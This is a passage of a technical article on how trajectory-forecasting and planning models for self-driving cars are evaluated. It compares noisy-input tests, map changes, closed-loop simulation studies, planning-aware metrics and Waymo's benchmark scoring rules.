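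The researchers added random errors to the position, speed and heading of road users visible to the recording car. The typical position error was a thousandth of the distance, or 5 centimetres at 50 metres. For road users it could not see, they assumed that other vehicles report the positions by radio. A vehicle that misjudges its own location passes this error on, so the researchers added further noise of up to 2 metres to these positions. The table shows the effect on DeMo++, which ranked eighth on the AV2 leaderboard at the time.

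| Added noise | minFDE, K = 6 | Miss rate, K = 6 | minFDE, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 m | 12% | 3.70 m |
| Sensor noise only | 1.39 m | 16% | 4.20 m |
| With radio noise of 0.5 m | 1.88 m | 23% | 5.50 m |
| With radio noise of 1 m | 2.52 m | 28% | 6.90 m |
| With radio noise of 2 m | 3.40 m | 33% | 9.03 m |

Higher-ranked models generally handled noise better. With 2 metres of radio noise, QCNet (13th) and DeMo++ each had a minFDE below 4 metres, compared with about 5 metres for SIMPL (134th). Forecast-MAE (80th) was an exception, doing worse than SIMPL.

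How the models were trained affected their accuracy on noisy tracks more than their design did. Salehi and colleagues retrained DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE on tracks with up to 2 metres of radio noise, then tested them with 5 metres. The retrained models had a minFDE of about 1.5 and 1.8 metres respectively, compared with about 3.0 and 9.8 metres for the original models when a Kalman filter cleaned their inputs. Much of Forecast-MAE's weakness therefore came from training only on clean tracks.

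The main objection is that the noise is synthetic and the retraining used the same kind. Real tracking software also loses a car behind a bus, confuses two neighbouring cars or reports a pedestrian who isn't there. The Shifts data are closer to real tracking output, because their tracks come from the detectors and tracker running on Yandex's cars. But Malinin and colleagues removed scenes with system failures or physically impossible motion, and the same software produced the future trajectories used for scoring.

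For a stricter test, a researcher could run a detector and tracker on the lidar data published for WOMD's validation set, give the resulting tracks to the forecasting model, and score the forecasts against Waymo's offboard labels. The scoring would have to include road users the detector missed, because planning depends on the miss rate among all road users. If the detector finds 90 of 100 cars and the forecasts are hits for 81 of those, the miss rate is 10% among detected cars but 19% among all cars.

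### Missing and outdated maps

None of these tests gives a model a wrong map. Bahari and colleagues bend the road and the traffic together, so their altered map is correct. A researcher could imitate an outdated map by bending or deleting lanes in the model's input and leaving every track as recorded. The recorded tracks would still be valid ground truth, which avoids the main objection to deleting road users.

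A test with imperfect maps should score missing maps and wrong maps separately. Without lanes, a model can still forecast from the past tracks, but a wrong lane may pull the forecast away from them. If a model's minFDE were 1.2 metres with the correct map, 1.6 metres with none and 2.5 metres with an outdated one, the car would do better to discard a map when there was reason to think it was outdated.

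The result may also change how we interpret the deletion test. Roelofs and colleagues treat a model's inferring the road from parked cars as a fault, which it is when the map is perfect. But when roadworks have moved the lanes, the other cars may be the best evidence of where the road now goes.

### Choosing a test

Whether to test with altered scenes, shifted conditions or imperfect inputs depends on the failure a developer expects. None of these tests shows whether a car would drive better, which requires a closed-loop test.

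| Feared failure | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant traffic alters the forecast | Delete a few irrelevant road users at a time | Change in each scene's forecast |
| The model neglects the map | Bend the road and traffic together, over a range of sharpness | Predicted positions off the road |
| A new city or season | Hold out one city or one kind of weather | Error and ranking by uncertainty, against a locally trained model |
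| Rare conflicts | Hold out scenes by danger score | Collisions above the recorded rate |
| Poor detection and tracking | Replace the past tracks with real tracker output | Misses among all road users, detected or not |
| Roadworks or an old map | Change only the map | Error against the correct map and no map |

A developer who corrects one failure should repeat the tests for the others. For example, training a model to rely more on the map should keep its forecasts on the road where it bends, but it may also make them follow a lane that roadworks have closed.

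## Checking whether better forecasts give better driving

A forecasting model helps a self-driving car only if its forecasts lead to better plans. AV2 and WOMD don't test this. An error counts the same whether or not it would have changed the car's plan, and the recorded road users can't react to how a car using the forecast would have driven.

### Equal errors with unequal consequences

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second. A slower car, at 10 metres per second, is 30 metres ahead in the next lane and will cut in after 2 seconds. Two models each have a minFDE of 3.5 metres for the slower car. Model A predicts the lane change but puts the car 3.5 metres too far ahead. Model B gets the distance along the road right, but none of its six modes includes the lane change, so its closest mode ends 3.5 metres to the side.

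With model A's forecast, the planner can start braking at once. It has 30 metres to remove a speed difference of 10 metres per second, which takes a gentle deceleration of 10²/(2 × 30) ≈ 1.7 metres per second squared. With model B's forecast, the planner holds its speed until the other car moves over. The gap is then 10 metres, so the planner must brake at 10²/(2 × 10) = 5 metres per second squared, even if it reacts instantly.

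Both forecasts are misses in AV2. Under WOMD's tighter sideways limit at 8 seconds, only model B's would be a miss. But it would still be a miss if the slower car were behind the self-driving car, where its lane change wouldn't matter.

### Putting forecasting models in front of a planner

The other road users' movements are also fixed in the recording. An oncoming driver who waited because the recording car went first might have gone if that car had held back. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a planning benchmark based on recorded traffic, therefore distinguishes three tests. In an open-loop test, the planner outputs a path but the car doesn't follow it. In a non-reactive closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements, so they sometimes hit it. In a reactive closed-loop test, the other road users respond to the simulated car.

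In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran eight forecasting models in SUMMIT, a simulator with reactive traffic. The models ranged from constant velocity to neural networks such as HiVT and LaneGCN. They paired each model with two planners. RVO treats the forecast paths as certain, while DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for other drivers' responses. The driving score averages safety, speed and smoothness over 50 drives.

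The researchers measured each model's average displacement error (ADE) both on scenes recorded in the simulator and during the drives themselves. The error on recorded scenes had no significant correlation with the driving score, and with DESPOT, less accurate models tended to have better driving scores. Lower error during the drives was associated with better driving scores for both planners, as expected.

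Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch with RVO and 70% with DESPOT to the "dynamics gap", the effect of the car's behaviour on what others do. If they measured the mismatch as the distance from a perfect correlation of −1, the correlation moved from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from 0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. With only eight models, −0.51 could easily be due to chance. The percentages also overlap with those for other causes. With RVO, scoring the best of six modes instead of one path removed 70% of the mismatch, so the two shares add up to more than 100%.

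Computing time mattered too. The table shows DESPOT's driving score when the simulator ran in real time and when the planner had about 30 times as long to compute.

| Model | Time per forecast | Score in real time | Score with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
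| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| Copying similar past tracks | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

Constant velocity beat HiVT by 0.137 in real time, but by only 0.008 with more time. The time limit made no difference to the RVO planner, which needs only one forecast per step, so how much a slow model harms driving depends on the planner. The models also received perfect positions for all road users, and the simulated traffic may have been easier to extrapolate than real traffic.

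### Large and small models in the same scenes

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, along with smaller versions of each. They trained the models on four datasets, including AV2 and WOMD, and ran them with two planners in 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan. One planner considers only the most confident path for each road user. The other prepares separate plans for different modes and delays choosing between them. The driving score runs from 0 to 1.

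| Source of forecasts | minFDE on familiar datasets | Score, one-path planner | Score, several-path planner | Collisions, several-path planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True futures | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 1.07 m | 0.654 | 0.837 | 6% |
| Wayformer, small | 1.15 m | 0.693 | 0.836 | 4% |
| AutoBot | 1.27 m | 0.585 | 0.790 | 8% |
| MTR | 1.31 m | 0.697 | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR, small | 1.40 m | 0.697 | 0.850 | 2% |
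| AutoBot, small | 3.20 m | 0.580 | 0.805 | 4% |
| Simple extrapolation | 5.37 m (one path), 2.60 m (six) | 0.697 | 0.748 | 4% |

Changing the planner raised the learned models' scores by 0.12 to 0.23, while the best and worst of these models differed by only 0.06 with the several-path planner. The one-path planner collided in 12% of scenes even when it was given the true futures.

The small MTR has 86% fewer parameters than the original and a larger forecasting error, but it drove best. This is weak evidence that smaller models are better. The two versions of MTR differed by 0.032 in average score, and a single collision can change that average by up to 0.02 because it sets the scene's score to zero. But the result suggests that a 9-centimetre difference in minFDE mattered little. Bouzidi and colleagues report that less than 15 centimetres separated the top 100 entries on AV2's leaderboard,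 and 8 centimetres separated the top 20 on Waymo's.

Larger differences in accuracy did affect the several-path planner. Its driving got worse once the average forecast error during the simulation exceeded about 1.3 metres, and it scored lowest with forecasts from simple extrapolation.

Entrants also submit only one forecast per scene, so the leaderboards can't measure how much a model's forecasts change from one time step to the next. AutoBot's changed about twice as much as MTR's, which may explain why it did badly with the one-path planner. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between forecast consistency and driving performance, but they used different planners. The traffic in the nuPlan scenes didn't react to the planner's car, so the study can't test Tran and colleagues' explanation, which is based on other drivers' reactions.

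### Doubling a score without changing the driving

nuPlan also scores how well a planner forecasts the self-driving car's own path. Its open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches what the human driver did over eight seconds. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared this score with closed-loop driving. All scores run from 0 to 100.

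| Planner | Method | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Fixed rule for following a lane and keeping a distance | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | Small neural network that extrapolates along the route | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based options and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with learned corrections after 2 seconds | 84 | 93 | 92 |

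IDM can lose open-loop points by taking a different lane from the human driver, even if it drives there safely. PDM-Open matches the human's choice better, but its small errors accumulate in simulation until the car leaves the road.

A planner can get a much higher open-loop score without driving any better. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, and PDM-Hybrid changes only what comes after. These changes double the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but have no effect on the driving.

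This result concerns planning the car's own path, so it doesn't prove that better forecasts of other road users are useless. But PDM-Closed assumes that all other road users keep their current velocity, and its high score suggests that nuPlan's ordinary scenes require little forecasting. Bouzidi and colleagues describe most of these scenes as relatively trivial, so they selected interactive ones.

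The benchmark may also favour rule-based planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that the reactive traffic follows a rule similar to IDM's, which could give IDM an unfair advantage. PDM-Closed did just as well with replayed traffic, but Dauner and colleagues designed it to choose between options in a way that resembles nuPlan's own scoring.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

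A planning-aware metric measures the difference between a plan made from the forecast and one made from the true future. In the cut-in example, model A's error would make little difference because the car brakes early in both plans. Model B's error would make a much larger difference, unless the slower car were behind.

Tran and colleagues describe two such methods. Planning KL Divergence, which was designed for object detection, measures how detection errors change the car's plan. CAPO gives more weight to road users who provoke stronger reactions. Both use recorded scenes, so the other drivers don't respond to the changed plan. The results also depend on the planner, so two companies with different planners could rank the same models differently.

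A researcher can also change one property of a forecast and see whether the same planner's decisions change. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) does this on AV2 by removing the information about which road users' futures belong together, while leaving each road user's own forecast unchanged.

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, propose a score that doesn't need a planner once a network has learned to recognise critical scenes:

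score = P × spread − (1 − P) × error,

where P is the estimated probability that the scene is critical. The idea is that a planner needs accurate forecasts on a quiet road but a wide range of possible futures at a busy junction.

The test of the new score used 9,059 nuScenes scenes, one planner and three learned forecasting models. The score's correlation with driving performance was 0.18 to 0.27, so it explains at most about 7% of the variation. Lower ADE went with worse driving (correlations of −0.34 to −0.40). These correlations are across scenes for the same model, not across models. Fast traffic, for example, could increase forecasting errors while letting the car make good progress, which would produce the ADE pattern even if more accurate models always led to better driving.

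The formula also rewards implausible forecasts. If P is 0.9, a forecast whose modes have a spread of 2 and an error of 1 scores 1.7, while one with a spread of 10 and an error of 3 scores 8.7. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to places a vehicle could physically reach, but that would still allow many unlikely futures.

### How Waymo scores simulated traffic

A reactive test is only as good as its simulated drivers. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition to build better ones using WOMD scenes. Entrants submit 32 simulated continuations of each scene, each lasting 8 seconds and covering up to 128 road users, including the self-driving car. The simulation must update all movements ten times a second in response to what has happened so far.

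The realism score, which Yao also used to test EP-Diffuser, measures how likely the recorded behaviour would be in the simulation. For each of nine measures, such as speed, a program sorts the simulated values into bins. If a quarter of the simulated speeds fall into the same bin as the recorded speed, the likelihood at that time step is 0.25. The program takes a geometric mean over time and then a weighted average of the nine results, in which collisions and road departures count double. Thirty-two copies of the real recording score only 0.722, because the program doesn't require events to happen at exactly the recorded times.

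The Wayformer baseline shows why accuracy on recordings isn't enough. It scored 0.575 when it made a new forecast every half second, but only 0.338 when it made one every tenth of a second, and its average error rose from 2.50 to 6.82 metres. A likely reason is that each new forecast starts from the model's own earlier output, so more frequent forecasts give errors more chances to build up.

The winning entry, described in *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), had an average error of 3.86 metres, compared with 2.13 metres for its rival MTR+++. It still scored higher for realism, 0.645 against 0.608, because the score rewards a range of plausible futures. The rankings by minADE and by realism also differed, although entries with lower minADE tended to score higher for realism.

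The main weakness is that entrants run the simulation themselves and also control the self-driving car, so the server can't check whether their simulated road users react step by step. An entrant could also make a poor planner look safe by discarding simulated futures that contain collisions, including those the self-driving car caused. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with a planner that the entrants don't control. They also note that WOMD contains few examples of rare behaviour such as close calls.

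A model can drive more realistically than another but less well. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755. Models that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.725, but they collided less and completed more tasks. Realism and driving quality can improve together when only the amount of training data changes. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that realism, collision rates and progress towards the goal all improved with more training scenes, levelling off at about 20,000 scenes for models that imitate human drivers.

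### How Waymo uses human ratings

Waymo's 2025 end-to-end challenge dropped the separate forecasting stage. A model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a route instruction such as "go left", and returns the car's own path for the next five seconds. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the 4,021 scenes, which show situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. Some cities appear only in the test set, so it tests generalisation to new places better than the random splits of AV2 and WOMD do.

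Trained raters compare three possible paths for each scene. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for being unsafe, illegal or late to react, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one path in every scene scores 6 or more.

A program then compares the model's path with the rated ones at 3 and 5 seconds. At 11 metres per second or more, the path earns a rated path's full score if it is within 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at 3 seconds, or 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. Outside those limits, the program divides each error by its limit and multiplies the score by 0.1^(r − 1), where r is the larger ratio. It takes the best match at each time, averages the two results and raises anything below 4 to 4.

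Suppose the best match is a path rated 9. The model's path is within the limits at 3 seconds but 2.7 metres to the side at 5 seconds, where r is therefore 1.5. The scores at the two times are 9 and 9 × 0.1^0.5 = 2.8, and the final score is their average, 5.9.

This method can give credit for a sensible path that the human driver didn't take, but only if the raters scored a similar one. A good path that resembles none of the three rated paths gets 4, the same as a path that hits a pedestrian. The limits are also loose enough that, if the best path stops 5 metres short of an obstacle, a path that ends 7 metres further on could hit the obstacle and still get full marks. And because the test is open-loop, the car never has to respond to the results of following its plan.

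Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between ADE and the rating-based score across 19 submissions, so the two scores measure different things. WayNet had one of the lowest ADEs but a much lower rating than most other models, while HMVLM had a high ADE and a high rating. To show that the ratings predict driving quality better than ADE does, the researchers would need to compare both scores with closed-loop results.

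### The case for distance errors

A single closed-loop test in CARLA, a common driving simulator, can take hours, and repeated runs can give different results. The outcome also depends on the planner, the controller and the simulated traffic. Anyone with the recorded futures can calculate minFDE in minutes, without choosing a planner, and get the same number as everyone else.

The strongest evidence that more accurate forecasts lead to better driving comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of one design, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving. With more training compute, the models assigned higher probabilities to what road users actually did, which lowered the training loss, and minADE also improved.

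The researchers then briefly trained the models to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulations. Ten times a second, a model generated 128 possible paths. A program chose one close to the others, with a bonus for progress, and the car followed it for a tenth of a second. A drive failed if the car caused a collision or covered much more or much less distance than the human driver. Models trained with more computation failed less often, and the failure rate followed a similar curve to the loss and minADE.

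Baniodeh and colleagues explain that earlier studies compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives, any of which could hide the relationship between forecasting and driving. Their own study changed only the scale, which makes the comparison cleaner but narrower. It shows that more training computation improves both forecasting and driving, but it doesn't show that every way of lowering minADE improves driving. Knoche and colleagues, for instance, lowered a model's minFDE just by choosing its six end points differently.

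The failure rule also favours models that progress like a human driver, which is what the training rewards. The same network both forecasts and plans, so the study doesn't show what happens when a company gives an existing planner forecasts from a better model.

### Conflicting results from 2026

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for planners of different designs. For seven of them, they compared the distance error of the planned path with the driving score in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, which isn't significant, but the seven pairs of scores they list give −0.14.

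The open-loop score from NAVSIM, which rewards progress as well as safety, did much better. Across eight planners, its rank correlation with the closed-loop Bench2Drive score was 0.90. The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which had the best safety results in NAVSIM and ranked third overall, but came fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score. The correlation for avoiding collisions was only 0.45, partly because nearly all the planners already avoided them in NAVSIM.

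The study covered only eight planners and concerns the car's own path, but its results suggest that the choice of measure matters as much as the choice between recordings and simulation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting at least one score from real recordings and one from a reactive closed-loop test. For a forecasting model, that would mean reporting its minFDE and its results with more than one planner, since Bouzidi and colleagues' ranking changed when they switched planners.
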